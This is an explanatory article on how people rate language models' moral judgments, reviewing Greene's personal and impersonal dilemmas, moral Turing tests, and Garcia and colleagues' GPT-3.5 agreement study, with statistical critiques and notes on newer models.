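# How people rate the moral judgments of language models in different kinds of scenario

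## The scenarios, the tests and what a rating measures

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can judge moral questions and give reasons for their judgments. Psychologists study how people rate these judgments by showing them short texts, some written by a model and some by a person, and asking which they agree with, which is better and who wrote each one. The results depend heavily on which scenarios the researchers choose and exactly what they ask the raters.

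In one scenario from *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), a man who wants money for drugs follows a passer-by into an alley and holds him at gunpoint. A university student wrote that this was wrong because the man hurt someone innocent, whether or not he pulled the trigger, and robbed a hard-working person to feed his addiction. OpenAI's model GPT-4 wrote that it was wrong because it violated the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy" and fed a cycle of addiction and harm.

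The two answers give the same verdict (whether the act is wrong) but different justifications (the reasons for the verdict), so a rater who prefers one must be responding to the reasons or the wording. In harder cases, someone who thinks it wrong to kill one person to save five may reject a well-argued text because it concludes that the killing is acceptable. If raters are asked only whether they agree, researchers cannot tell that reaction from a dislike of the argument.

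### Greene's scenarios

Many of the harder cases come from a philosophical puzzle in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone hits a switch that sends it onto another track, where it will kill one. Most people would hit the switch. In a second version, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people say not to push, although the number of deaths is the same. Greene and colleagues (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, proposed that people respond differently because the thought of pushing a man to his death upsets them more than the thought of hitting a switch.

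Brain scans are too noisy for a comparison of just two scenarios, so the team assembled 60 and used pilot participants' responses to separate the moral dilemmas from the rest. Two coders then judged whether the act in each moral dilemma was likely to cause serious bodily harm, whether that harm would fall on a particular person or group, and whether it would come from deflecting an existing threat onto someone else. A moral dilemma counted as personal if the answers were yes, yes and no, and as impersonal otherwise.

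| Category | How a scenario gets in | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Personal moral dilemma | Serious bodily harm to particular people, with no deflected threat | Pushing the man off the footbridge; stealing one person's organs to give to five others; throwing people off a sinking lifeboat |
| Impersonal moral dilemma | A moral question that fails at least one of the three tests | Switching the trolley to the other track; keeping the money from a lost wallet; voting for a policy likely to cause more deaths than its alternatives |
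| Non-moral scenario | Pilot participants' responses mark it as a practical choice | Taking a bus or a train when time is short; choosing which of two coupons to use |

The trolley and footbridge dilemmas fall into different categories only because of the question of whether the harm comes from deflecting a threat. Greene and colleagues reasoned that a person who redirects a threat has "edited" the harm, not "authored" it. The impersonal category holds every dilemma that isn't personal, so it includes both the lost wallet and the runaway trolley.

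Researchers used the scenarios to test what became known as the dual-process theory of moral judgment. Kahane (2012), in *On the Wrong Track*, splits the theory into two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that automatic processing (fast and effortless) generates deontological judgments, which treat an act as forbidden even when it would bring about a better outcome. The second is that controlled processing (slow and effortful) generates utilitarian judgments.

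In each of two experiments, nine undergraduates read the dilemmas in a scanner and pressed a button for "appropriate" or "inappropriate". Personal dilemmas produced more activity in areas that earlier work had linked to emotion, and less in areas linked to working memory. In the second experiment, Greene and colleagues also measured response times. People who approved of a personal harm took longer to answer than people who rejected it, as one would expect if they had to overcome a first emotional reaction. The other two categories showed no such difference. Their follow-up, *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004), reported that regions associated with abstract reasoning and cognitive control were more active when people worked through difficult personal dilemmas.

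Researchers in this field call it a utilitarian verdict when someone approves of harming one person to save others. The label describes the answer, not necessarily the moral views of the person who gives it. Kahane points out that most of the minority who would allow the push think it merely permissible, whereas utilitarianism would require it. These people may hold ordinary views about duties and think that five lives outweigh the duty not to harm in this case.

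### Objections to the categories

McGuire, Langdon and colleagues (2009), in *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*, showed that the response-time result did not hold up, because a small number of items had produced it. Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, accepted this and explained that the personal set contained several "dilemmas" in which the harm had no serious justification, which nearly everyone rejected quickly.

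An invented example shows how that skews an average. Suppose approving and refusing both take six seconds in twenty dilemmas, and five more dilemmas get only refusals, which take three seconds each. If each dilemma counts once, refusals average 5.4 seconds and approvals average six. Approval looks slower, even though the two answers took equally long in every dilemma that got both.

Kahane and Shackel (2010), in *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement*, give an example of a bad item. A young architect visits a building site with a boss who makes everyone miserable, and considers pushing him off the building to get rid of him. This meets all three criteria for a personal dilemma, yet no moral theory recommends pushing him. Kahane and Shackel asked five moral philosophers to classify the whole battery by the considerations at stake. Only 48% of the personal dilemmas and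 45% of the impersonal ones set better consequences against a duty not to harm. *Sidetracked by trolleys* criticises later researchers' continued use of the original items.

Another objection is that the categories differ in more than how directly the reader acts. Horne and Powell (2016), in *How Large Is the Role of Emotion in Judgments of Moral Dilemmas?*, noticed that all the personal dilemmas seemed to involve physical harm, while only about half of the impersonal ones did. The personal ones are also more gruesome, and include cutting off a man's head and smothering a baby. People who rated the texts for Horne and Powell found the personal dilemmas both more harmful and more graphic.

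They then wrote eight scenarios as closely matched pairs. In one, a fire threatens a space station and the crew can survive only if a module loses its oxygen. The reader either pushes an astronaut back into the module (the personal version) or presses a switch that seals the door before he reaches it. People still approved less of the personal versions, but the extra anger and disgust these provoked, beyond the reaction to any moral dilemma, had almost disappeared. So the gap in verdicts looks real, and emotion probably explains less of it than Greene's team first thought.

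Kahane points out another confound in the footbridge case, where the utilitarian verdict is also the counterintuitive one. A difference between utilitarian and deontological judgments there might only reflect the effort of going against an intuition. In other cases the utilitarian answer is the intuitive one, as when most people find it obvious that one should lie to prevent a murder. Kahane reports a brain-imaging study in which intuitive judgments had similar neural correlates whether they were utilitarian or deontological, and so did counterintuitive judgments.

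Greene replies that the theory never depended on the categories. He calls the personal/impersonal division a guess that he had expected to replace soon, and points to later experiments that don't use it. In one, people did a second mental task while judging personal dilemmas that reliably divide opinion. The second task slowed utilitarian verdicts but did not change the speed of the others. Kahane objects that the theory predicts the task would also make utilitarian verdicts rarer, and it did not. Dale and Gawronski write in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims* that many cognitive scientists have rejected the theory on empirical grounds.

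Many researchers use the scenarios without taking a side in that dispute. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), for example, took its scenarios from Greene's set to compare answers by people and by GPT-3.5 models. But the objections limit what a comparison by category can show. If raters side with the model on personal dilemmas and with humans on non-moral choices, the reason might be the directness of the harm, the gore, a larger share of items to which any sensible person says no, or a handful of odd scenarios. Adding raters would not settle which, because a thousand people reading the same 25 dilemmas give a precise answer only about those 25. Results for each item would help, and so would matched pairs like Horne and Powell's.

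Agreement ratings also depend on the mix of verdicts. Most people refuse to push the man, so most raters already agree with the verdict of a text that refuses. If a model rejects such acts more often than the human writers do, its agreement ratings on personal dilemmas will tend to be higher even if its reasons are no better.

### Moral and conventional wrongs

A second contrast between scenarios, taken from research on how people distinguish kinds of wrongdoing, is between moral and conventional transgressions. Moral transgressions, such as hitting a classmate, typically involve harm, and people judge them wrong everywhere, even if the authorities permit them. Conventional transgressions usually harm nobody directly and are wrong only because of a social rule, so wearing pyjamas to school is no longer wrong if the teacher allows it. Aharoni and colleagues drew their ten scenarios from both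 kinds.

This division differs from Greene's. In his moral dilemmas, the reader chooses between two courses of action that both have serious drawbacks, while in a transgression scenario the reader judges whether and why something a person has already done was wrong. Conventional transgressions also differ from non-moral scenarios, because breaking a dress code violates a rule and taking the train instead of the bus does not. The meaning of a finding about "moral versus non-moral" answers therefore depends on which contrast the researchers used.

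### Two moral Turing tests

Researchers usually compare such answers from people and machines using a framework based on the Turing test, which a computer passes if human judges cannot tell its replies from a person's. In 2000 the philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral Turing test, in which judges read moral discourse from a human and a machine and try to say which is which. A machine they cannot identify would count as morally intelligent on some definitions of the term.

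A machine can fail the original moral Turing test because its answers are too good. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs of answers and has learned to expect more careful ones from the machine. If the machine's answer is visibly more careful in 80 pairs, the judge identifies it 80 times by quality alone, and it fails. Allen and his co-authors therefore proposed a comparative moral Turing test, in which the judge decides which answers are more moral, not which came from the machine. The machine passes if its answers are rated equal or better, so those 80 answers would help it pass.

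Aharoni and colleagues ran modified versions of both tests. They put the comparison first so that raters would judge quality before learning that a computer had written anything, which makes these blind ratings.

Neither test measures moral ability alone. Judges may recognise a machine by its spelling or the length of its sentences, which have nothing to do with ethics. Passing the comparative test also depends on who wrote the other text, since a response that beats a hurried student's may lose to an experienced counsellor's. In the detection test, accuracy far below chance shows that judges can distinguish the texts, just as accuracy far above chance does. If half the texts are by machines, a judge who is right 20% of the time can usually tell the two kinds apart but labels them the wrong way round.

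### What "preference" can mean

Researchers use quite different measurements to conclude that raters prefer humans or AI. One is agreement, which records whether the rater endorses what a text says. Garcia and colleagues asked about the verdict and the justification separately and averaged the two answers. A text scores 1 if the rater accepts both, 0.5 if only one and 0 if neither, so a score of 0.5 doesn't show which one the rater accepted.

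Rated quality is different from agreement. Raters may find a text intelligent or virtuous and still disagree with it, just as a teacher can give a high mark to an essay whose conclusion she rejects.

In a forced choice, the rater must pick one of two texts, so the result doesn't show how large a difference the rater sees between them. If every rater would give the model's answer 71 points out of 100 and the human's 70, the average gap would be one point, but every rater would pick the model's answer. Aharoni and colleagues reduced this problem by letting raters answer "no preference" when they compared quality, but raters had to choose when they guessed which text came from the computer.

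Trust concerns the author more than the text, because it is the rater's willingness to rely on a source where there is no way to check it. Willingness to ask for advice depends even less on the text, since people can refuse to consult a machine before reading anything it has written. Garcia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people strongly preferred human advice on moral issues, and other research in which a substantial proportion seemed willing to delegate moral decisions to AI. Neither result contradicts a blind rating that favors the machine's text, because blind raters judge the text without knowing its source.

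Small changes in wording can affect even the verdict. Greene's participants said whether an act was "appropriate". Kahane and Shackel observe that this leaves open whether the act is allowed or required. They cite an experiment on dilemmas like the footbridge in which 69% of responses called the act wrong, which suggests that about 31% found it permissible, but only 8% said they would do it. A rater could therefore accept a text that says "I would not push him" but reject one that says "pushing him is wrong".

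Most of the studies discussed here use Cohen's d to express the size of a difference, so that results from different scales can be compared. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. For example, in Horne and Powell's matched dilemmas, the personal versions averaged 2.98 on a six-point scale of approval and the impersonal ones 3.75, a difference of 0.77. The standard deviation was about 1.8, so d is a little over 0.4; they report 0.42.

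By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores followed a bell curve, a d of 0.42 would mean that a randomly chosen rating of an impersonal version is higher than a randomly chosen rating of a personal one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Horne and Powell had 616 participants, enough to detect an effect of that size easily, but many people still judge the other way.

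## Agreement with human and model answers across three kinds of scenario

Garcia and colleagues made the fullest comparison across Greene's three categories. Their raters agreed more with people's answers than with models' answers on practical questions, but the reverse was true for personal moral dilemmas. The models were text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, two GPT-3.5 models from OpenAI that date from 2022, so the findings are about systems several generations older than the chatbots of late 2026.

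### How the researchers collected the texts and ratings

Thirty people from Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies, each answered all 60 scenarios with a yes-or-no verdict and a typed justification. The researchers also gave every scenario to each model 30 times, which produced 1,800 human answers and 1,800 from each model. They set the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary between attempts, to 0.7 so that the answers would differ somewhat, as people's do.

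The human answers were combined with davinci-002's in one set of texts and with davinci-003's in another. The researchers removed answers with no clear verdict, such as "it depends" or a text that argued both sides and never chose. This cut the davinci-002 set from 3,600 texts to 3,542 and the davinci-003 set from 3,600 to 3,420. The same 30 people wrote the human half of each set, so davinci-003 presumably gave at least 122 of the removed answers, about 7% of its total. Raters didn't see the removed answers, though some may have been careful responses to hard dilemmas.

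New participants then rated the texts. In one group, 77 people judged 46 texts each from the davinci-002 set, and in the other, 76 people judged 45 each from the davinci-003 set. This gives 3,542 and 3,420 ratings, exactly the number of texts in each set, so each text had a single rater. Raters answered three yes-or-no questions about each text: whether a human or an AI wrote it, whether they agreed with the verdict, and whether they agreed with the justification. The researchers told them to expect both kinds of author and paid a five-cent bonus for each correct guess. Raters weren't told who wrote each text, but they had a reason to think about authorship while deciding whether they agreed.

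The researchers shuffled each set before dividing it among the raters. A typical rater would therefore have seen about 32 of the 60 scenarios, some of them more than once, and about half the texts they read would have come from a model. No rater had to choose between a person's answer and a model's answer to the same scenario.

The agreement gap by actual source is a rater's average agreement score for human texts minus the same rater's average for model texts. Suppose a rater reads eight human texts on personal dilemmas. She accepts both the verdict and the justification in three, only one of the two in another two, and neither in the last three, so her average score is 0.5. She also reads eight model texts and accepts both parts of four, one part of two and neither part of two, which averages 0.625. Her gap is 0.5 minus 0.625, or −0.125, and the minus sign means that she agreed more with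 the model. Garcia and colleagues calculated this gap for each kind of scenario and tested whether the average across raters differed from zero.

### Agreement by actual source

The average gap pointed in opposite directions for practical choices and personal dilemmas.

| Scenarios | Model | Raters agreed more with | Cohen's d | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | Both | Human texts | 0.58 | about 13,500 |
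| Impersonal moral | Both | Neither (no significant gap) | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Personal moral | Both | Model texts | 0.49 | 586 |
| Personal moral | davinci-003 | Model texts | 0.67 | 232 |
| Personal moral | davinci-002 | Neither (no significant gap) | 0.31 | 0.72 |

A gap is statistically significant if one that large would rarely occur by chance when there is no real difference. The Bayes factor estimates how much better the data fit a real gap than no gap, which a significance test does not do. A factor of 586 is strong evidence for a gap. For impersonal dilemmas, a factor of 0.39 means that the data fit no gap about 2.6 times as well as a real gap, which is only weak evidence that raters were indifferent. The factor of 0.72 for davinci-002 on personal dilemmas is close to 1 and hardly favours either possibility.

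The data suggest a larger advantage for davinci-003 than for davinci-002 but don't establish it. The gap was significant only for davinci-003. This doesn't show that raters preferred only that model, because the two gaps could still be similar in size. If raters' gaps varied about equally in the two groups, the published test statistics put the difference between the models at about 1.6 standard errors, below the roughly two that researchers usually require.

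The published effect sizes also look somewhat too large. Dividing the average gap by the standard deviation of the raters' gaps gives about 0.41 for non-moral scenarios and 0.35 for personal dilemmas, instead of 0.58 and 0.49. The published figures are larger by a factor of about 1.4, the square root of two, which would be expected if the calculation treated the scores for human and model texts as coming from two separate groups of raters. Both methods put the results in the same order, but the smaller figures are easier to convert into numbers of people. If the gaps follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.35 means that about 64% of raters agreed more with the models on personal dilemmas and 36% agreed more with the human writers. Each rater's gap is based on only a handful of texts, so much of the variation between raters is probably due to chance.

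### What the writers and the models chose

Raters' agreement with a text depends partly on its verdict. Both the human writers and the two models approved of the proposed act more often in impersonal dilemmas than in personal ones. The effect size (d) was 0.69 for the human writers, 2.23 for davinci-002 and 12.11 for davinci-003.

A d of 12 is enormous by the standards of psychology, and most of it probably comes from how alike the model's answers were. The researchers treated each of a model's 30 runs as if it were a participant, and runs of one model vary far less than people do. Suppose that 30 people approve of 55% of impersonal acts and 40% of personal ones, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. The difference of 15 points gives a d of about 0.7. Now suppose that a model approves of 60% and 20%, and its runs differ by only 3.3 points. Its difference of 40 points is less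 than three times as large, but d comes out at 12. (These percentages are invented.)

Garcia and colleagues suggest that davinci-003 may show a "correct answer" bias, in which training towards socially accepted responses makes a model's answers less varied. They also conclude that neither model was more utilitarian than the human writers, and that davinci-003 was less utilitarian than them in personal dilemmas.

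That conclusion treats approval of an act as the utilitarian answer, but the researchers list as a limitation that they did not classify individual responses as utilitarian or deontological. The philosophers in Kahane and Shackel's study found that only about half of Greene's personal dilemmas set better consequences against a duty not to harm. Refusing to push an unpleasant boss off a building lowers a model's approval rate, but a utilitarian would refuse too. A safer conclusion is that davinci-003 approved of fewer acts in the personal dilemmas than people did.

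### How the account changed between preprint and article

An earlier version of the study, *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024), put more weight on the differences between people and models. It reported that their judgments were misaligned. Both tended to reject the morally complex utilitarian dilemmas, but the models were more sensitive to personal framing. The abstract of a revised preprint, whose title begins *A Moral Turing Test to assess How Subjective Belief and Objective Source*, does not mention a misalignment. The 2026 article reports that the effects ran in broadly the same direction for people and models, with finer differences in how often they approved of the acts. It still finds that davinci-003 was more sensitive to personal framing than people were.

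The researchers collected their data between February and May 2024, months before they posted the first preprint that October, so the change of emphasis does not come from new participants. The later versions also differ on how accurately raters guessed the author. The revised preprint's abstract puts accuracy below 70%, while the article's abstract puts it below 75%, which fits the 71% that the article reports for the davinci-003 set.

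### Better reasons or more popular verdicts

Garcia and colleagues suggest that dual-process theory may explain why raters preferred the model texts. According to the theory, deliberate reasoning can resolve the conflict that a personal dilemma creates. Raters who feel this conflict may therefore welcome an answer that seems carefully reasoned, and the models' answers may have seemed more reasoned than the hurried human ones. The researchers acknowledge that the theory is disputed. They also did not ask raters how well reasoned the texts were, so the study did not directly measure the quality on which the explanation depends.

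It may simply be that the model's verdict matched the rater's more often. Take an invented dilemma in which 80% of raters reject the act. Human writers reject it 60% of the time and the model 90% of the time. A rater and a text agree if both reject the act or both approve of it, so agreement with the verdict is:

- for human texts, 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, or 56%
- for model texts, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, or 74%

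Raters agree with the model's verdicts 18 percentage points more often than with the human writers', although the model's reasoning need not be any better. More generally, if a share *r* of raters reject the act, and human writers reject it at rate *h* and the model at rate *m*, the gap in verdict agreement (human minus model) is (2*r* − 1) × (*h* − *m*). With the numbers above, that is 0.6 × −0.3, or −0.18.

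Raters can agree with a model more often than with human writers even if the writers and raters hold the same mix of views. Suppose 70% of both groups refuse to push the man. A randomly chosen writer and rater will then agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while a model that always refuses will agree with 70% of raters. The model's rate is 12 points higher because it always gives the majority's answer, whereas some writers give the minority's. This may well have happened with davinci-003, whose answers varied very little. The writers and raters both came from Prolific and mostly lived in the United Kingdom, so their views were probably similar.

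Matching verdicts could also explain why people's answers did better in non-moral scenarios. Suppose 85% of both writers and raters would take the bus. Raters would then agree with human answers about 75% of the time. If a model recommended the bus in only 60% of its answers, raters would agree with it 57% of the time. These figures are invented too, and the real gap may have had other causes. The idea that raters want careful reasoning in hard cases does not predict a preference for human answers in easy ones without a further assumption, such as that people know more about buses and computers from experience.

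The verdict is only half of the agreement score. If raters accepted the justifications equally often whoever wrote them, the 18-point difference in the example would shrink to nine points in the combined score. But people who think an act is wrong will seldom accept an argument for doing it. If their answers about the justification were always the same as their answers about the verdict, the full 18 points would remain. The true effect of matching verdicts is probably between nine and 18 points.

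Other evidence suggests that models and people can reach the same verdict for different reasons. Machidon (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, had people and several language models label 500 items from a benchmark of moral judgments and give the grounds for each label. The models often agreed with the majority of the human annotators, but even then they put different weight on considerations such as harm, respect, promise-keeping and what someone deserves. A score that combines agreement on verdicts with agreement on reasons hides such differences.

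Garcia and colleagues could test the two explanations with their existing data by comparing only texts that reach the same verdict on the same dilemma. If davinci-003's refusals still won more agreement than human refusals, matching verdicts could not be the reason. If the advantage disappeared, better reasoning could explain little of it.

The researchers could also look at how divided raters were about each dilemma. The verdicts are yes or no, so a rater who disagrees with a text's "yes" would presumably have said "no", and the researchers can estimate how many raters reject each act. Where raters split evenly, 2*r* − 1 is zero and the model gains nothing from its verdicts, however often it refuses. If the model's advantage comes from its verdicts, it should be largest where nearly everyone agrees. If raters are instead looking for help with a difficult choice, the advantage should be largest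 in the dilemmas that divide them. Each scenario has only about 30 ratings of human texts and 30 of model texts in each set, so the gap for a single dilemma has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 25 percentage points, but a pattern might still be visible across all the moral dilemmas.

The published results lean towards the explanation that people agreed with the models' texts because the verdicts matched their own. Davinci-003 rejected personal harms more often than people did, and its texts had the larger advantage on personal dilemmas. The smaller advantage of davinci-002's texts disappeared after the researchers had them rewritten in a more human style with the same meaning. This is only weak evidence that style or reasoning mattered, because the advantage was not statistically significant to begin with. Garcia and colleagues recommend further work on how a model's moral leanings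 affect agreement. Until someone separates the effect of the verdicts from that of the reasoning, the result for personal dilemmas is poor evidence that people find a model's moral reasoning better.

### Limits of the study

The researchers did not preregister the study, meaning they did not publicly commit to their hypotheses and analysis before seeing the data. They could have scored agreement or defined an ambiguous answer differently, and a reader cannot tell which of these decisions they made in advance. They did correct for the number of comparisons, which reduces the risk of a chance finding. The strongest results, for non-moral scenarios and for personal dilemmas overall, would probably hold under modest changes to the analysis, but the difference between the two models might not.

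About 90% of the raters lived in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, and all were fluent in English, so the study cannot show whether people elsewhere would respond the same way. If the verdicts explain the models' advantage, that advantage could shrink or reverse among people who approve of these acts more often.

The standard for human answers was also modest. Garcia and colleagues report that the experiments took 45 minutes on average. If that average applies to the people who wrote the answers, they had about 45 seconds to read each scenario, reach a verdict and type a justification. A text can be better than one of these answers without being better than the best argument a thoughtful person could make.

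The significance tests also treat the scenarios as fixed. Suppose a model leads by 40 points in four of 20 personal dilemmas and ties in the other 16, for an average lead of eight points. With enough raters, that lead will be highly significant, and another group of raters would find it again with the same dilemmas. But a new set of 20 might contain none like those four, and then the lead would disappear. An analysis that allowed for variation between scenarios as well as between raters would show how far the result extends beyond Greene's list.

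The scenarios vary widely in difficulty. In one, the reader can leave an injured man at the roadside to protect a car's leather upholstery. Davinci-003 wrote that this would be wrong because life matters more than possessions, and few people would disagree. Answers to scenarios like this can raise a model's agreement score without showing how it handles a real dilemma.

### Newer models

Garcia and colleagues call their findings a snapshot of GPT-3.5 and say that researchers should repeat the tests with newer systems and remeasure the models' advantage on personal dilemmas. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication that uses models from 2025 or 2026 to compare agreement with human and model texts across the three kinds of scenario, though several newer studies address part of this comparison.

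In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues studied later models on similar dilemmas, including personal and impersonal ones. To check the utilitarian scores that the models had produced, they asked people on Prolific to rate about 1% of the models' arguments. The correlation between the scores and the human ratings was 0.58 overall, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. It was 0.70 for impersonal dilemmas and 0.53 for personal ones, though these figures are based on only 29 and 42 cases. The ratings show that people and models roughly agree about how utilitarian an argument is, but not whether people prefer a model's argument to a person's.

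*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) used the switch and footbridge dilemmas. Participants gave their own judgment, read an argument against it from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and rated how persuasive the argument was. This measures how much a model's argument appeals to people who initially disagree with it. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) did compare a model's texts with a person's, but it used the even older GPT-4 and dilemmas from a newspaper's ethics column. Raters found the model's advice and the columnist's about equally useful. Neither study can show whether the preference for model texts depends on Greene's categories.

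*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) includes much newer systems and scores responses from people and models on criteria such as honesty, long-term benefit and practical wisdom, which are drawn from three moral theories. On a scale of 0 to 100, the human responses averaged 74, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 83 and GPT-5 averaged 89. GPT-5 scored higher than the human responses on every criterion, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on all but one. But a high score for practical wisdom does not mean that a reader agrees with the answer, and the scores are not broken down by personal and impersonal dilemmas.

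Other researchers have compared only the verdicts. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) gave 12 scenarios from earlier studies of people to ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet, and compared the models' responses with people's. Studies like this can show whether a model's verdicts are likely to match those of its readers, which the simpler explanation depends on.

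Evidence from OpenAI's later models suggests that the agreement between human and model answers may have changed. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, gave more utilitarian responses to the trolley and footbridge dilemmas than GPT-4o did. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated their work with four models and several wordings of each question. On the trolley dilemma, the difference largely came from the wording. GPT-4o often refused to answer when asked "Should I...?", but all four models gave utilitarian answers to versions such as "Is it morally permissible...?". On the footbridge dilemma, the reasoning models tended to be more utilitarian across wordings, although they also often refused to answer or gave a non-utilitarian verdict.

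If matching verdicts explain Garcia and colleagues' result, a model like that could lose the advantage that davinci-003 had. In the invented dilemma, 80% of raters and 60% of human writers reject the act. If a newer model rejected it only 30% of the time, raters would agree with its verdict in 38% of cases, compared with 56% for the human texts. The 18-point lead would become an 18-point deficit, even if the newer model's arguments were far better. Under the original rules, the researchers would also remove refusals and other answers without a clear verdict, so raters would see only the dilemmas on which the model gave one. A repeat of the study with current models would therefore need to report how often each model declined to answer, and to compare texts that reach the same verdict.

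## Agreement and the rater's guess about who wrote the text

The raters in Garcia and colleagues' study also guessed whether a human or an AI had written each text. They agreed less with texts they thought an AI had written, even in personal dilemmas, where they agreed more with texts a model had actually written. Garcia and colleagues conclude that people like a model's answers to hard moral questions but think humans wrote them. The link between guesses and agreement is fairly solid for these GPT-3.5 texts, but its cause is much less clear. The evidence that people like the model's answers and the evidence that they attribute them to humans also come mainly from different groups of people.

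### How often raters guessed correctly

Raters identified the author correctly 64% of the time in the davinci-002 set and 71% in the davinci-003 set. Both rates are well above the 50% expected from random guessing, but a rater who is right 64% of the time still misidentifies the author of about 17 of 46 texts.

Raters, including a third group described below, earned an average bonus of £1.46. At five pence per correct guess, that is about 29 correct guesses. Random guessing would have earned about £1.14, so careful guessing added only about 30 pence. The bonus still gave raters a reason to use any clue they could find, including whether an answer sounded like something a person would think. They earned nothing for agreeing or disagreeing.

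In the davinci-003 set, raters were better at identifying who wrote a moral text than a non-moral one. The difference was about the same for impersonal dilemmas (d = 0.57) and personal ones (d = 0.56). In the davinci-002 set, the kind of scenario made no significant difference. Garcia and colleagues describe davinci-003's answers as more pedantic and repetitive, which may explain why it was easier to identify even though it is the more advanced model.

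Readers may find current models harder to identify. Untrained readers usually perform near chance in controlled studies, according to *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026). In *Confidence without consensus?*, clinicians correctly classified 62% of the human-written abstracts of urology papers, but 49% of those written by three language models. They recognised 40% of the abstracts by Anthropic's Claude. Scientific abstracts follow stricter conventions than answers to moral dilemmas, so these figures don't measure how well people would identify current models' moral answers.

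The urology figures also separate human texts from the model's, while the 64% and 71% figures combine them. An overall accuracy of 71% could mean that raters recognised 71% of both kinds of text, or 85% of the human texts and 57% of the model's. In the second case, they would have mistaken more of the model's texts for human ones.

### Agreement by believed source

Garcia and colleagues calculated the agreement gap by believed source from the same agreement scores, but grouped the texts by each rater's guess about who wrote them. A positive gap means the rater agreed more with texts she thought a human wrote.

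| Scenarios | Set of texts | Cohen's d | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | Both | 0.67 | about 219,000 |
| Impersonal moral | Both | 0.31 | 3.1 |
| Personal moral | Both | 0.50 | 499 |
| Personal moral | davinci-002 | 0.84 | 7,759 |
| Personal moral | davinci-003 | 0.11 (not significant) | 0.16 |

All the gaps favour texts that raters believed to be human. The evidence is strong for non-moral scenarios and personal dilemmas but weak for impersonal ones. For davinci-003's set in personal dilemmas, though, the data fit the absence of a gap about six times as well as they fit a real one. The effect sizes seem too large by a factor of about 1.4, as do those for the gap by actual source. These tests leave out nine of the 153 raters, presumably because those raters made the same guess about every text of some kind, leaving nothing to compare.

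In personal dilemmas, people who rated the davinci-003 set agreed more with the model's texts than with the human ones, but their agreement had no detectable link to their guesses about who wrote each text. People who rated the davinci-002 set showed no significant preference by actual source, but they agreed much more with texts they called human. The gap in agreement between texts called human and texts called the model's probably does differ between the two sets, since the difference is about three standard errors if raters' gaps varied about equally in both groups.

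This is a problem for Garcia and colleagues' "LLM authorship paradox", the claim that people prefer a model's answers while believing that humans wrote them. Different people rated the two sets, and both parts of the paradox are significant together only when the researchers pool the two sets. One group clearly preferred the model's answers but showed little sign of thinking that humans had written the answers they liked. The other group did tend to think so, but had no clear preference for the model's answers. Garcia and colleagues mention this split among their limitations.

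The accuracy figures also make a strong version of the claim doubtful. Suppose people read 100 of davinci-003's answers to personal dilemmas, correctly call 71 of them AI, and agree with 60 (an invented figure). They called only 29 human, so they must have thought an AI wrote at least 31 of the 60 they agreed with. If they had recognised only 57 of the model's answers, they could have thought humans wrote up to 43 of the 60. The direct test would be to take the model's texts that raters agreed with and count how many they called human, but the article reports no analysis that sorts texts by both true and believed author.

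### Whether the guess or the opinion came first

The gap has at least two possible explanations. Belief may shape agreement, as stated in the title of the 2026 article, with raters agreeing less once they decide that an AI wrote the text. Or raters may first decide whether they agree and then use their opinion as a clue to the author.

Suppose people read 200 texts and agree with 100 of them based only on what the texts say. When they then guess who wrote each text, they are more likely to guess AI if they disagreed with it.

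| | Called AI | Called human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Disagree | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The raters agree with 40 of the 100 texts they called AI and 60 of the 100 they called human. No one changed an opinion because of a belief about the author, yet there is a gap of 20 percentage points. Concluding from this gap that the guess about authorship affected agreement would be a reverse inference, because the numbers show only that the two go together. The questionnaire listed the guess before the two questions about agreement, but that doesn't settle which came first, because people can form an opinion while they read.

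Guessing this way may be sensible. Someone who finds it monstrous to push a man off a bridge might doubt that another person would recommend it. In non-moral scenarios, where raters did agree more with human texts, guessing this way would also have earned them money. For example, if they rejected 20 of 100 human texts and 30 of 100 model texts, calling every rejected text AI would be right for 30 of 50 texts, or 60% of the time. In personal dilemmas it would have misled them, because they rejected human texts more often than the model's.

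Some of the gap could also arise even if raters' guesses and opinions don't influence each other. If raters can partly tell human texts from model texts and prefer the content of one kind, part of that preference shows up when researchers sort the texts by guess. If there are equal numbers of human and model texts and raters identify both with the same accuracy *a*, this part of the gap by believed source is (2*a* − 1) times the gap by actual source. At 71% accuracy, a 10-point preference for human texts would produce a 4.2-point gap in favour of texts that raters called human.

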